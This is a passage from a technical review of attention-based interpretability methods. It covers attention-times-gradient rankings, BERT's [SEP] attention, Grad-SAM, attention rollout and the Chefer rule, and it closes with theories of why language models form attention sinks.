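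The main experiment removed items in ranked order until the model's decision changed. A good ranking should put the items behind the decision at the top, so that few removals are enough. Serrano and Smith compared four rankings: by attention weight, by the gradient of the chosen class's probability with respect to the weight, by the product of the two, and at random. Ideally, they would have compared each ranking with the smallest set of items that changes the decision, but finding that set means trying an exponential number of combinations.

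To see how the rankings can differ, suppose a classifier attends to four words in a review and calls the review positive when the products sum to more than zero.

| Word | Attention weight | Gradient at the weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| "film" | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| "superb" | 0.30 | 2 | 0.60 |
| "charming" | 0.04 | 3 | 0.12 |
| "slow" | 0.16 | −1 | −0.16 |

The total is 0.56, so the review counts as positive. The attention ranking puts "film" first, and removing it has no effect on the decision. Removing "superb", which is second, changes it. The gradient ranking puts "charming" first, but this word has so little attention that the total stays positive without it, and the decision changes only when "superb" is removed next. The product ranking puts "superb" first, so the first removal changes the decision.

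The actual results partly followed this pattern. In 10 of the 16 models with encoders, the gradient ranking gave a smaller decision-changing set than the attention ranking for over half of the test documents. In all 16, the documents for which the gradient ranking gave the smaller set outnumbered those for which the attention ranking did by at least 1.6 to 1. The product ranking often needed slightly fewer removals than the gradient ranking.

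The advantage of the product was more consistent for the first item removed. In all 24 models, removing only the product's top item changed the decision more often than removing only the most attended item. In 14 of the 24, removing only the gradient's top item changed the decision less often than removing only the most attended item. This is what one would expect if the gradient ranking sometimes starts with an item that the model barely attends to, like "charming" in the example.

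In the models without encoders, attention did about as well as the gradient or better, and the product was still often the most efficient. Decisions in these models also changed after the fewest removals. Models with convolutional encoders needed more removals, and models with recurrent encoders needed the most, often a large share of a document with hundreds of words. Serrano and Smith suggest that recurrent encoders spread the evidence for a class across many vectors. If nearly every vector favours the same class, the average of the remaining vectors will favour it until very few are left, so no ranking can change the decision quickly.

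Renormalisation matters less in this experiment than one might expect. The final layer of these classifiers is linear, so scaling up the average vector scales every class's score by the same factor, apart from any constant terms, and the highest-scoring class stays the same. In the example, removing "film" and renormalising doubles the total to 1.12, but the review was already classified as positive. Counting changed decisions therefore suits the product, which predicts the effect of removal without renormalisation. But the count would not reveal the large errors the product can make about the size of the output when the removed item is a sink.

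Serrano and Smith acknowledge that they studied only text classification and only the last attention layer of each model. That layer used a simple form of attention with a single learned query, so the experiments did not cover transformers, which have many heads and layers of self-attention. They also warn that whether the decision changes would be too coarse a measure for a language model, because its most likely next word can change for almost any reason.

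Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021) later compared the same three scores on five datasets and with five encoders, including BERT, in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*. They deleted the top-ranked token from the input text itself, so the encoder had to run again on the shortened text. The table gives the average percentage of decisions that changed.

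| Form of attention | Attention weight | Gradient | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, as in Serrano and Smith | 8.4 | 8.2 | 11.7 |
| Scaled dot product, as in transformers | 5.4 | 6.9 | 8.2 |

The product ranked first under both forms of attention, so its advantage did not depend on removing vectors inside the model. The gradient alone was no better than attention in the first row. All the percentages are low, again showing that one token rarely decides a classification. Some of these models used vectors from BERT, but their attention weights came from an extra layer on top of it, so the comparison doesn't test the product on BERT's own heads.

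### BERT's attention to [SEP]

Clark and colleagues examined the attention heads in BERT. They ran the base version, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, on 1,000 Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens. Each passage began with the special token [CLS] and contained two paragraphs, each followed by the separator [SEP]. In layers 6 to 10, the two [SEP] tokens together received more than half of the attention, compared with about 1/64 if attention were spread evenly. Heads in the earliest layers focused on [CLS] instead, and those in the last layers focused on full stops and commas.

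The researchers considered two explanations. One was that [SEP] collects information about its whole paragraph for other tokens to use. If so, [SEP] should attend widely to the text, but in the heads in question it gave more than 90% of its attention to itself and the other [SEP].

The other explanation was that a head attends to [SEP] when its function does not apply. Many heads have a recognisable function. For example, the tenth head of layer 8 links direct objects to their verbs, correctly 87% of the time. Words other than nouns have no such verb to attend to, and in this head they attend mostly to [SEP]. Clark and colleagues called this a "no-op", a programmer's term for an instruction that does nothing.

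Clark and colleagues tested the no-op explanation on BERT's training task of predicting hidden words. They computed the magnitude of the gradient of the loss with respect to each attention weight. From layer 5, attention to [SEP] becomes high and the gradients for the weights on [SEP] become very small. They concluded that attending more or less to [SEP] does not substantially change BERT's outputs, and that this supports the no-op explanation.

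The BERT experiment used the gradient without multiplying it by the attention weight. A small gradient alone doesn't show that [SEP] contributes little, because a sink's large attention weight can still make the product large. Suppose [SEP] has a weight of 0.6 and a gradient of 0.01, while an ordinary word has a weight of 0.004 and a gradient of 0.1. The gradient at [SEP] is ten times smaller, but the product is 15 times larger (0.006 against 0.0004).

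### The length of the value vectors

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured the length of the vector that each token adds to the attention layer's output. They computed this vector by multiplying the token's value vector by the head's output matrix and scaling the result by the attention weight. On almost the same Wikipedia passages, [SEP], [CLS] and punctuation generally contributed little, although their attention weights were large.

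The more attention a head gave to [SEP], the shorter the vector usually was, so the two offset each other. The rank correlation between attention weight and vector length was −0.69 for [SEP], −0.34 for [CLS], −0.25 for full stops and commas, and close to zero for all other tokens.

Kobayashi and colleagues also found that common words generally have shorter vectors than rare ones, with a rank correlation of 0.75 between a word's frequency rank and the length of its vector. They suggest that BERT uses length to limit the influence of frequent, uninformative words. Since [SEP] is among the most frequent tokens, this could partly explain why its vectors are short. Frequency cannot explain the correlation of −0.69, because that correlation compares [SEP] only with itself across heads, and its frequency is the same in every head.

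Short value vectors also explain the small gradients, because the gradient at an attention weight scales with the length of the value vector. The weighted lengths also limit the product of attention and gradient, so this study largely makes up for Clark and colleagues' omission of the weight.

*Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà, 2022) points out that length is an imperfect measure of contribution. It ignores direction, and a few unusually large entries can dominate it because the calculation squares every entry. The paper instead measures how close each token's vector lies to the layer's output. The problems with length mostly affect conclusions about long vectors, so the conclusion about [SEP] is fairly safe.

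*On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) supports this with a different analysis of the same kind of data. BERT's value vectors have 64 entries. If a text has more than 64 tokens, some value vectors must be combinations of others, and many different sets of attention weights then produce exactly the same output. With at least 66 tokens, this holds even for weights that are all positive and sum to 1. Brunner and colleagues split the attention weights into a part that affects the output, which they call effective attention, and a part that doesn't. On the Wikipedia passages, the peak at [SEP] in the middle layers disappeared from effective attention, as did a peak at punctuation in the last layers.

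However, effective attention was identical to ordinary attention for texts shorter than 64 tokens. In such texts, a [SEP] token with a very short value vector would still get a high attention weight, even though it added almost nothing to the output. Effective attention weights can also be negative, so they are no longer shares of attention.

### What happens when attention moves elsewhere

All these measurements concern what [SEP] contributes. Clark and colleagues drew a broader conclusion, that attending more or less to [SEP] hardly changes the output, and the gradient doesn't establish this. It holds the other weights fixed, whereas in the model any attention that leaves [SEP] has to go to other tokens. If a small amount δ moves from [SEP] to token *k*, the change in the loss *L* is approximately

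$$\Delta L \approx \delta\,(g_i \cdot v_k - g_i \cdot v_{\text{SEP}})$$

When the gradient at [SEP] is close to zero, only the first term remains, so the effect of moving attention away from [SEP] depends almost entirely on the token that receives it. Suppose the gradient is 0.01 at [SEP] and 0.5 at some word. Lowering the weight on [SEP] by 0.1, with all other weights fixed, changes the loss by 0.001. Moving that 0.1 to the word changes the loss by about 0.049, or 49 times as much.

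Bastings and Filippova report a more general form of this objection from Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten, who argue that a causal explanation requires being able to change one variable while keeping all the others fixed. They say this isn't possible for attention in a neural network.

The no-op explanation implies that moving the attention should matter, because a head needs a harmless place to put its attention only if attending to the text would do harm. If the non-nouns in the verb-finding head could not attend to [SEP], they would have to take in information from words irrelevant to the head's function. So [SEP] can matter by keeping other information out, like the sink in the earlier worked example. The small gradients and short vectors show only that [SEP] adds little itself. Kobayashi and colleagues do not make this distinction clear when they describe the earlier result as showing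 that changes in these weights do not affect BERT's predictions, since the evidence was a gradient.

*Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment that did move attention. The researchers took versions of BERT trained further on seven language tasks, such as judging whether two sentences have the same meaning. Attention to [CLS] and [SEP] remained strong after this training. They then disabled heads one at a time by giving every token the same attention weight. In a 128-token input, this would reduce the combined share of two [SEP] tokens to 1/64 and give almost all of the rest to the text.

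On every task, disabling certain heads improved performance, by up to 1.2 percentage points for a single head, while disabling others reduced it. Equalising the weights in the whole first layer raised accuracy by 3.2 points on one task. These small and inconsistent effects suggest that BERT could often do without a particular head's attention pattern, at least for classification. They are weaker evidence about [SEP], because equal weights also destroy any useful pattern a head had, and an average over the whole text may do less harm than strong attention to one wrong word. A more direct test would block only [SEP], let the softmax renormalise the other weights and measure how well BERT predicts hidden words.

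Later evidence for the no-op explanation came from training modified versions of BERT. *Quantizable Transformers* (2023) describes two changes that make it easier for a head to do nothing: stretching and clipping the softmax, or adding a gate that can scale down the head's output. Heads in both modified models still showed partial no-op behaviour, but without the extreme values elsewhere in the network that the standard model needed to produce it. The comparison of attention patterns relies on selected examples, but it suggests that it is useful for these heads to do nothing and that a sink is only one way to achieve this.

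## Gradient-weighted attention maps across many layers

Serrano and Smith computed attention times gradient for a single attention layer. BERT-base has 144 heads in 12 layers, each with its own table of attention weights, so explaining its output means combining 144 tables of products into one score per token. The simplest way is to add them up. Another is to multiply them layer by layer to follow information that passes through several tokens before reaching the output.

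### Adding up the products

*Grad-SAM* adds up the products in BERT models that classify texts. In a model with *M* layers, *H* heads per layer and *N* tokens, the score of token *j* is

$$r_j = \frac{1}{MHN}\sum_{l=1}^{M}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_{ij}^{(l,h)}\,\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{\partial L}{\partial a_{ij}^{(l,h)}}\right)$$

The maximum clips negative gradients to zero because many of BERT's attention weights are close to zero but have negative gradients. The product of each such weight and its gradient is tiny, but together these products can cancel the few large positive ones.

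To test this, the researchers masked all but the highest-scoring 20% of tokens in news articles and 30% in film reviews, then measured how well BERT still classified the texts. The table gives the F1 scores.

| Quantity added up | News topics | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.855 | 0.837 |
| Gradient | 0.792 | 0.715 |
| Gradient, clipped | 0.911 | 0.946 |
| Product | 0.778 | 0.743 |
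| Product, clipped (Grad-SAM) | 0.921 | 0.949 |
| Full text, for comparison | 0.942 | 0.957 |

The product of attention and gradient did best when clipped, but when unclipped it did worse than the attention weights alone. The clipped gradient by itself was almost as good as the clipped product, so most of the improvement came from clipping and little from multiplying by the attention weight. Serrano and Smith had good results with the unclipped product, but in their experiments each item had only one product, so small negative values could not build up.

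A second test masked the top 20% of tokens and measured how much accuracy fell. The unclipped product did slightly better than attention weights on all four datasets, and the clipped product did better still. But on news articles, ranking tokens by the attention they receive from [CLS] lowered accuracy by 17.7 points, while Grad-SAM lowered it by 14.

Clipping also changes what the score means. Without clipping, the sum of a token's products estimates the effect of removing the token's contributions without renormalisation. Suppose a word raises the output by 0.3 through one head and lowers it by 0.3 through another. Its unclipped score is the net effect, 0, but its clipped score is 0.3. The clipped score therefore measures only the evidence for a class.

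Clipping negative products to zero can give a sink a high score again. Suppose 100 tokens each give a sink 90% of their attention, and the gradient is 0.01 for half of these weights and −0.01 for the other half. The unclipped products cancel, but the clipped ones add up to 50 × 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.45. A word that receives 5% of the attention from each of five tokens, with a gradient of 1 each time, scores 0.25.

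Grad-SAM avoids the problem by setting the scores of [CLS], [SEP] and the padding token [PAD] to minus infinity, on the grounds that these tokens cannot provide good explanations. So its results don't show whether multiplying attention by its gradient would have removed BERT's sinks. Excluding tokens by hand is also harder in a model such as GPT-2, where the sink is usually the first word of the text.

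### Attention rollout

A sum over layers treats a token's vector in layer 10 as if it still belonged only to that token, although earlier layers have mixed in information from others. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace this information back to the input. They average the attention weights over the heads of each layer to get a single table *W*. To represent the residual connection, they mix *W* in equal parts with the identity matrix *I*, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. They then multiply the tables:

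$$\text{rollout} = A^{(M)}A^{(M-1)}\cdots A^{(1)}, \qquad A^{(l)} = \tfrac{1}{2}W^{(l)} + \tfrac{1}{2}I$$

Matrix multiplication adds up all the paths between two tokens. If token C takes a share of 0.4 from token B in the second layer, and B took 0.5 from token A in the first, this path adds 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to A's score for C.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether a missing verb is singular or plural. They replaced each input token in turn with an "unknown" marker and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. Rollout had a rank correlation of 0.71 with these changes, compared with 0.29 for the last layer's attention weights but 0.69 for the first layer's. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, found that rollout gives stable maps for an image model but locates objects poorly.

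Rollout can also make a sink look more important with every layer. Suppose the second token in a causal model gives 90% of its attention to the first and 10% to itself. After mixing with the identity matrix, the second token keeps a share of 0.55 in each layer. After 12 layers it keeps 0.55¹², or less than 0.1%, and the first token has the rest, even if its value vectors are all zero. Abnar and Zuidema warned that causal masking would bias rollout towards initial tokens, and recommended correcting for the number of tokens each position can attend to. They also suggested, as future work, adjusting the attention weights with gradients.

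Later the same year, Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) weighted attention maps by gradients across many layers in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*. They objected that rollout gives the same map whichever class is being explained and does not separate evidence for a class from evidence against it. Their method combined gradients with layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the output into shares and passes them back through every part of the model. Relevance propagation requires special code for each type of layer.

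### The rule of Chefer, Gur and Wolf

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, simplified the method by using the attention weights in place of the propagated shares. For each layer, they multiply every attention weight by its gradient, replace negative products with zero and average over the heads:

$$\bar{A}^{(l)} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\max\!\left(0,\ A^{(l,h)}\odot\frac{\partial L}{\partial A^{(l,h)}}\right)$$

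The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. A table *R* holds the accumulated score of each input token for each position. It starts as the identity matrix, because at first every position holds only its own token, and each layer in turn updates it:

$$R \leftarrow R + \bar{A}^{(l)}R$$

For a classifier that predicts from [CLS], the [CLS] row of *R* gives the scores of the input tokens. After two layers, *R* equals *I* + *Ā*⁽¹⁾ + *Ā*⁽²⁾ + *Ā*⁽²⁾*Ā*⁽¹⁾. Grad-SAM's sum leaves out the last term, which represents paths through an intermediate token.

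Two implementations of the rule can produce different maps because the order of clipping and averaging matters. If one head has a product of 0.3 and another has −0.3, clipping first gives an average of 0.15, while averaging first gives 0. *DEX-AR* (2026), a method for explaining models that generate text about images, uses a version of the rule as a baseline but sums the heads before clipping. This version computes a separate table *R* for each generated token, then sums the image scores over all the tokens.

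Some models process images and text separately and connect them through co-attention, in which tokens of one kind attend to tokens of the other. Chefer and colleagues keep extra tables of scores for these connections. They also rescale each row of the self-attention scores to sum to 1 before combining them with a co-attention layer, because multiplying by gradients makes the accumulated values small.

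### Performance in tests

They tested image classification on ViT-Base, a vision transformer that divides an image into square patches and treats each as a token. They masked parts of photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, in order of their scores, measuring accuracy as they went. The table gives the area under the accuracy curve for the class the model predicted. The comparison includes Grad-CAM, an older method that weights a layer's features by their average gradients.

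| Method | Highest scores masked first (lower is better) | Lowest scores masked first (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | 23.99 | 45.55 |
| Attention rollout | 20.05 | 53.10 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.06 | 41.52 |
| Chefer and colleagues, 2020 | 17.03 | 54.16 |
| Chefer and colleagues, 2021 | 17.32 | 54.61 |

The simpler 2021 rule did about as well as the method it replaced. It beat plain rollout by a moderate margin, 2.7 points in one direction and 1.5 in the other.

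The lead was much larger on DETR, a model that draws boxes around objects. Chefer and colleagues used each method's scores to outline the objects in 5,000 photographs. Average precision was 13.1 for their rule, 7.2 for the 2020 method, 5.6 for attention weights and 0.1 for rollout. These scores are low even though the test was made easier by counting an outline as correct at an overlap of 0.2 instead of the usual 0.5 and leaving out small objects. The 2020 method also had no rule for co-attention, so the researchers had to adapt it and used only the last co-attention table. On LXMERT, which answers questions about images, accuracy held up well even after they removed more than 80% of the image tokens, lowest-scoring first.

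*On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2024) tested the rule independently with a stricter measure. The measure divides the pixels of each image into ten groups by score and replaces one group at a time with the image's average colour. It then compares every pair of groups. The difference in their scores counts in the method's favour if the higher-scoring group had the larger effect on the model's confidence, and against the method otherwise. The result lies between −1 and 1, and random scores get about 0.

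The rule of Chefer and colleagues did best of ten methods, with an average of 0.46 over three vision transformers. Grad-CAM scored 0.11. Wu and colleagues also measured how much the gradients and the combination of layers each contributed:

| Layers used | Attention only | Attention times gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| All layers | 0.25 | 0.46 |

The gradients clearly mattered more. The 2020 method had shown a similar pattern, as its results were only moderately worse when it used just the layer closest to the output.

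Results on other models are less favourable. *SkipPLUS* (Mehri, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2024) found that the rule fell behind Grad-CAM on EVA Large, a stronger vision transformer. *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging* (Barekatain and Glocker, 2025) compared Grad-CAM with Gradient Attention Rollout, a method closely related to the rule, on images of blood cells and breast ultrasound scans. It concludes that Grad-CAM was consistently better, but in its tests of masking the most important pixels, across four models and two datasets, each method won four of the eight comparisons.

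### What happens when contributions are multiplied

In September 2026, Cui and Fan questioned whether multiplying across layers makes sense. Their argument starts from the small linear model described earlier. In each of its layers, the products of attention and gradient, counting the residual connections, sum to the output. Each product is therefore already a contribution to the output, and multiplying two contributions doesn't give another contribution. For example, if a model predicts a length in metres, the products are also in metres. Multiplying products from two layers gives square metres, which the rule then adds to metres.

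Plain rollout doesn't have this problem because attention weights are shares without units. The rule of Chefer and colleagues multiplies the attention weights by gradients but leaves the identity matrix as it is. With *P*₁, *P*₂ and *P*₃ for the tables of products in the three layers, it computes

$$(I+P_3)(I+P_2)(I+P_1) = I + \underbrace{P_1+P_2+P_3}_{\text{single-layer terms}} + \underbrace{P_3P_2+P_3P_1+P_2P_1+P_3P_2P_1}_{\text{cross-layer terms}}$$

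Cui and Fan calculated both groups of terms for the original inputs and for inputs 10,000 times as large, using the same attention weights for both. The table shows the [CLS] row, from which the rule takes its scores.

| Inputs | Terms | [CLS] | First patch | Second patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Single-layer | 0.0234 | 0.0472 | 0.0496 |
| Original | Cross-layer | 0.0001 | 0.0010 | 0.0013 |
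| 10,000 times as large | Single-layer | 233.5 | 472.5 | 495.8 |
| 10,000 times as large | Cross-layer | 10,553 | 4,788,000 | 8,576,600 |

With the original inputs, the cross-layer terms add only 2 to 3% to the patches' scores. Scaling the inputs makes each product 10,000 times as large, so a term that multiplies products from two layers grows by a factor of 100 million, and a term from three layers by a factor of a trillion. The patches' cross-layer terms are then at least about 10,000 times as large as their single-layer terms.

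This matters because the two patches' relative scores change too. Because the model is linear, one can calculate their exact contributions to the original output, which are 0.0439 and 0.0516. The second patch therefore supplies 54% of the output at any scale, but the rule gives it 51% of the two patches' combined score with the original inputs and 64% with the larger ones. Measuring the output in tenths of a millimetre instead of metres would have the same effect without changing the model's behaviour.

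The model also contains an extreme sink. In the first layer, [CLS] receives 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 of the attention from the three tokens, but its value vector is zero, so the gradients at these weights and the resulting products are also zero. From the second layer on, [CLS] contains information from the patches and its products are positive. Its final score is about a fifth of the total in its row. The rule reports only the patch scores, so it discards the [CLS] score, although all the information in [CLS] came from the patches.

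### Why the rule works anyway

Cui and Fan attribute the rule's good results to the products being small in real models. They computed the clipped and averaged products in ViT-base for 5,000 ImageNet images, which gave more than two billion values. The mean was about 0.00002, and only four values reached 1.

A rough calculation for ViT-base, which has 12 layers and 197 tokens, suggests that the cross-layer terms add little. If every value equalled the mean of 0.0000212, the paths between two tokens through one pair of layers would add 197 × 0.0000212², or about 0.00000009, and all 66 pairs would add about 2% to the sum of the single-layer terms. This is only an indication, because the real values are very uneven. Cui and Fan also tested this directly by removing image tokens in the order given by the full rule and in the order given by the single-layer terms alone. The resulting curves were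 nearly identical.

So in ViT-base, the rule mostly adds up the products in the [CLS] row of each layer. Mehri and colleagues had already described Grad-SAM as the same method with summation in place of rollout. They also found that multiplying small numbers across layers shrank the scores of some other rollout methods almost to zero, but this rule's scores did not shrink that way. The expansion above explains the difference, because its single-layer terms stay at full size however small the cross-layer terms become.

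The rule therefore also hardly traces information back through intermediate tokens, which was the purpose of rollout. Suppose patch B takes in information from patch A in layer 5, and [CLS] takes it from B in layer 10. If both products are 0.001, this path adds 0.001 to B's score but only 0.000001 to A's. A map can still highlight the right region if A and B are close together or belong to the same object.

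The critique applies less clearly to models with co-attention. In these models, the rule rescales the accumulated self-attention scores to sum to 1, which converts them to unitless proportions and makes them large enough to affect the result. Cui and Fan also report small average products for LXMERT and DETR, but they measured them before this rescaling. Their figures therefore don't show that cross-layer terms are negligible in DETR, where the rule had its largest lead.

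Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, compare adding and multiplying on a model that classifies breast MRI scans. They removed patches in order of importance by preventing the model from attending to them. The area under the confidence curve, where lower is better, was 0.336 for Gradient Attention Rollout, 0.412 for Grad-SAM and 0.512 for a random order. The gap between the two methods could come from multiplication, or equally from Grad-SAM adding up the attention from all tokens instead of following what reaches the classification token. When they averaged each method's maps over all classes, using the absolute size of the gradients, the gap disappeared (0.409 against 0.403). The scores also depended on how patches were removed. When black squares replaced the patches, the three original scores were 0.346, 0.352 and 0.355, so a random order did about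 as well as either method.

Cui and Fan distrust removal tests in general because the parts of an input can depend on one another. They compare these tests to judging a father's contribution to having a child by imagining him absent. There would be no child, so he would get all the credit and the mother none. This is a reasonable warning about interpreting the scores, but it doesn't undermine their own comparison, which only needed to show that two rankings have nearly the same effect. Their critique therefore doesn't change the rule's measured performance on ViT-base. It does change the explanation for that performance, because adding the single-layer terms gives almost the same results and a ranking that doesn't depend on the units of the output.

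As a replacement, Cui and Fan propose Cumulative Asset Holdings. They compare the output to a fixed amount of money that the patches hold at the start and exchange in each layer, until [CLS] holds all of it. A patch's score is the sum of its holdings at the input of every attention layer. They calculate these holdings with integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a baseline to the actual input. The method avoids multiplying contributions and replaces the single gradient with a more accurate estimate. But it still assigns information to the patch that holds it in a given layer, even if the information came from another patch, and it needs many gradient computations per layer (256 steps in their example). Cui and Fan evaluate the method only by the error of the integrated gradients and show example maps for illustration, so there is no evidence yet on how it compares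 with the 2021 rule in removal tests.

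## Why language models form attention sinks

In 2019 Clark and colleagues suggested that BERT's heads attend to [SEP] when their function does not apply. Most theories of sinks in text generators extend this idea to the first token. Not all of these theories predict that the sink's value vector is short, which matters for attention times gradient because the product depends on that vector.

### Surplus attention

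*Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "attention sink" in a study of how to keep a chatbot running indefinitely. A natural way to limit the KV cache is to keep only the keys and values of the most recent tokens. This works until the text outgrows the cache and the first tokens drop out. The table shows the effect on Llama-2-13B, a 2023 model, on a book of 65,000 tokens.

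| Tokens in the cache | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 1,024 most recent | 5,158 |
| First 4 and 1,020 most recent | 5.40 |
| 4 line breaks in place of the first 4, and 1,020 most recent | 5.60 |

The line breaks worked almost as well as the original words, so what mattered was the position and not the meaning.

Xiao and colleagues attribute the collapse to the softmax, which makes the attention weights from each token sum to 1 even when no earlier token matches its query. The head therefore has to put the surplus attention somewhere. Every later token can attend to the first tokens, so training can turn them into sinks more easily. Deleting these sinks is an ablation with renormalisation, and all the other weights rise sharply because the sinks held so much of the attention.

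The experiment deletes the sink's key and value together, so it shows that the model depends on the sink, but not how much of the damage comes from the inflated weights and how much from the missing value vector. The dependence varied widely between models. Without the initial tokens, perplexity rose from 12.1 to 17.9 in Falcon-7B and from 12.1 to 21.6 in Pythia-12B, but from 15.0 to 460 in MPT-7B and from 9.6 to 3,360 in Llama-2-7B.

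### A key without a value

In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) examined why the first token attracts attention. In Llama-3-8B, its hidden state has a much larger norm than those of other tokens, but its keys and values have much smaller norms. A key with a small norm would normally give a low pre-softmax score, but the first token's score is high because its key points in nearly the same direction as the other tokens' queries. Gu and colleagues conclude that the first token acts as a key bias, a nearly constant term in the softmax that stores surplus attention and adds little to the output.

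They tested this by training Llama-style models of about 60 million parameters with an explicit bias. Each head had an extra learned key that belonged to no token and, in some models, an extra value vector. The sink rate in the table is the percentage of heads that, on average, give more than 30% of their attention to the extra key or to the first token.

| Addition to each head | Sink rate of the extra key | Sink rate of the first token | Loss on new text |
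|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 18.18 | 3.73 |
| Learned key, value of zero | 73.34 | 0.00 | 3.72 |
| Learned key and value | 72.76 | 0.04 | 3.72 |
| Learned value only | – | 17.53 | 3.73 |

The extra key took over the first token's whole function, even though it supplied nothing to the output. Gu and colleagues then gave the extra key a fixed value vector and varied the vector's length. The models used the key as a sink only when this vector was fairly short. The key's sink rate was still 70% at length 1, but it fell to 44% at length 5 and to only 1.5% at length 20, where the first token's sink rate rose to 26%.

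Gu and colleagues also replaced the softmax with a sigmoid, which computes each weight separately and doesn't make the weights sum to 1. The sink rate fell from 18% to 0.4%. When they kept the sigmoid but divided the weights by their sum, it rose to 30%. The sinks therefore seem to be caused by the requirement that the weights sum to 1, not by the exponential function. In models with 1 billion parameters, the unnormalised sigmoid lowered the sink rate from 45.11% to 2.46% but raised the loss slightly, from 3.07 to 3.10. To compare the rates, they rescaled the unnormalised sigmoid's weights to sum to 1 when computing the sink rate, but not when running the model.

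### Protection against over-mixing

The theories so far describe a single head that has nothing useful to add. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that idle heads also benefit the network as a whole. If attention mixes the tokens' vectors too strongly in too many layers, the vectors become more and more alike. In the extreme case, called rank collapse, they all approach their common average. In a milder form, called representational collapse, the vectors of the last two tokens become nearly identical when a long text ends with the same token repeated. Attention that goes to a sink doesn't mix the other tokens together, so it slows both processes.

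Barbero and colleagues measure mixing by how much a small change in token *i*'s initial vector can alter token *j*'s final vector. For a model with *M* layers, they prove the bound

$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial x_j^{(M)}}{\partial x_i^{(0)}} \right\rVert \le C^{M} \sum_{k_1,\ldots,k_{M-1}} \bar a_{j,k_{M-1}}^{(M)} \cdots \bar a_{k_2,k_1}^{(2)}\, \bar a_{k_1,i}^{(1)}$$

Here *x* is a token's vector and *ā* is the attention weight summed over the heads of a layer, plus a term for the residual connection. *C* limits how much any one layer can magnify a change. The sum covers all the routes information can take from *i* to *j*. If a sink receives 90% of the attention in every head, the weights on other tokens are about a tenth of what they would otherwise be, and a route with three steps between different tokens contributes about a thousandth as much. Deeper models and longer texts have more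 routes, so the theory predicts stronger sinks in both. However, the result is only an upper limit, and the derivation treats the attention weights as fixed.

Three experiments support the theory. The first changed one word of a text, such as "greatest" to "best", and followed the effect through Gemma 7B. The change spread much further when the beginning-of-sequence token, which is the model's sink, was left out. But in the same paper's training runs, leaving this token out of a model that had always seen it in first position lowered the sink rate from 91% to 0.05% and raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. If Gemma is equally dependent on the token, removing it would also have broken the model, which could explain why the change spread further.

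The second experiment varied the context length, the number of tokens a model can read at once during training. All the models had about 120 million parameters and trained on 5 billion tokens. Sinks were almost absent with a context of 128 tokens and became much more common with longer contexts, until the rate levelled off. The models' final losses were similar.

The third experiment measured the share of heads in the Llama 3.1 models that put more than 80% of their attention on the first token. It was 46% in the 8-billion-parameter model (32 layers), 73% in the 70-billion model (80 layers) and 78% in the 405-billion model (126 layers). These models also differ in width and number of heads, so depth may not be the cause. Among the five model families that Gu and colleagues compared, only Pythia had clearly more sinks in its larger models. In Llama-2, for example, the rates were 92.5% at 7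 billion parameters and 91.7% at 13 billion. Gu and colleagues used a lower threshold of 30%, which may have hidden a trend because almost every head passed it.

The results on context length and size fit the prediction, but they don't rule out simpler explanations. A longer text contains more tokens that are irrelevant to any given query, so the surplus-attention theory would also predict more sinks.

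### A task that requires a sink

Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proved that a softmax model cannot do a certain simple task without a sink. Each text in the task starts with a special token that has no content. One later token, at a random position *t*, carries a mark that makes it the trigger. All tokens after the first have random content. The model must output the average of the tokens so far at the trigger and zero everywhere else:

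$$y_i = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{t-1}\displaystyle\sum_{k=2}^{t} x_k & \text{if } i = t \\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

By the main theorem, a model with one attention layer must form a nearly perfect sink if its worst error is small enough. For any ε, δ > 0, there is an error level η > 0 such that any one-layer model whose worst error is at most η gives the first token a weight of at least 1 − ε at every position except the trigger, with probability at least 1 − δ.

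The proof is by contradiction and starts with a model that succeeds without such a sink. At some position other than the trigger, this model gives substantial weight to an ordinary token, even though its output there must be close to zero. Ran-Milo shows that the token's value vector must then be close to zero too, because in a short text few other tokens are available to cancel its contribution. But the head uses the same matrix to compute the value vectors it averages at the trigger. If that matrix shrinks ordinary tokens to zero, the average loses the content it is supposed to contain.

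The task also determines the sink's value vector. At the first position, the head can attend only to the first token, and the correct output is the default, zero, so the first token's value vector must be close to zero. If we add the same constant vector to every target, including the one at the trigger, we get an equivalent task in which the sink's value vector equals that constant.

For models with several layers, Ran-Milo proves only that at least one layer has a strong sink at one or more positions. This matched the experiments on 16-token texts. In a model with four layers of four heads each, some heads had clear sinks, but one head in the last layer gave the first token almost no attention. Ran-Milo also constructs a solution without sinks using ReLU attention, which turns negative scores into weights of zero and does not require the weights to sum to 1. Trained models with ReLU attention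 had no sinks and solved the task about as accurately as softmax models.

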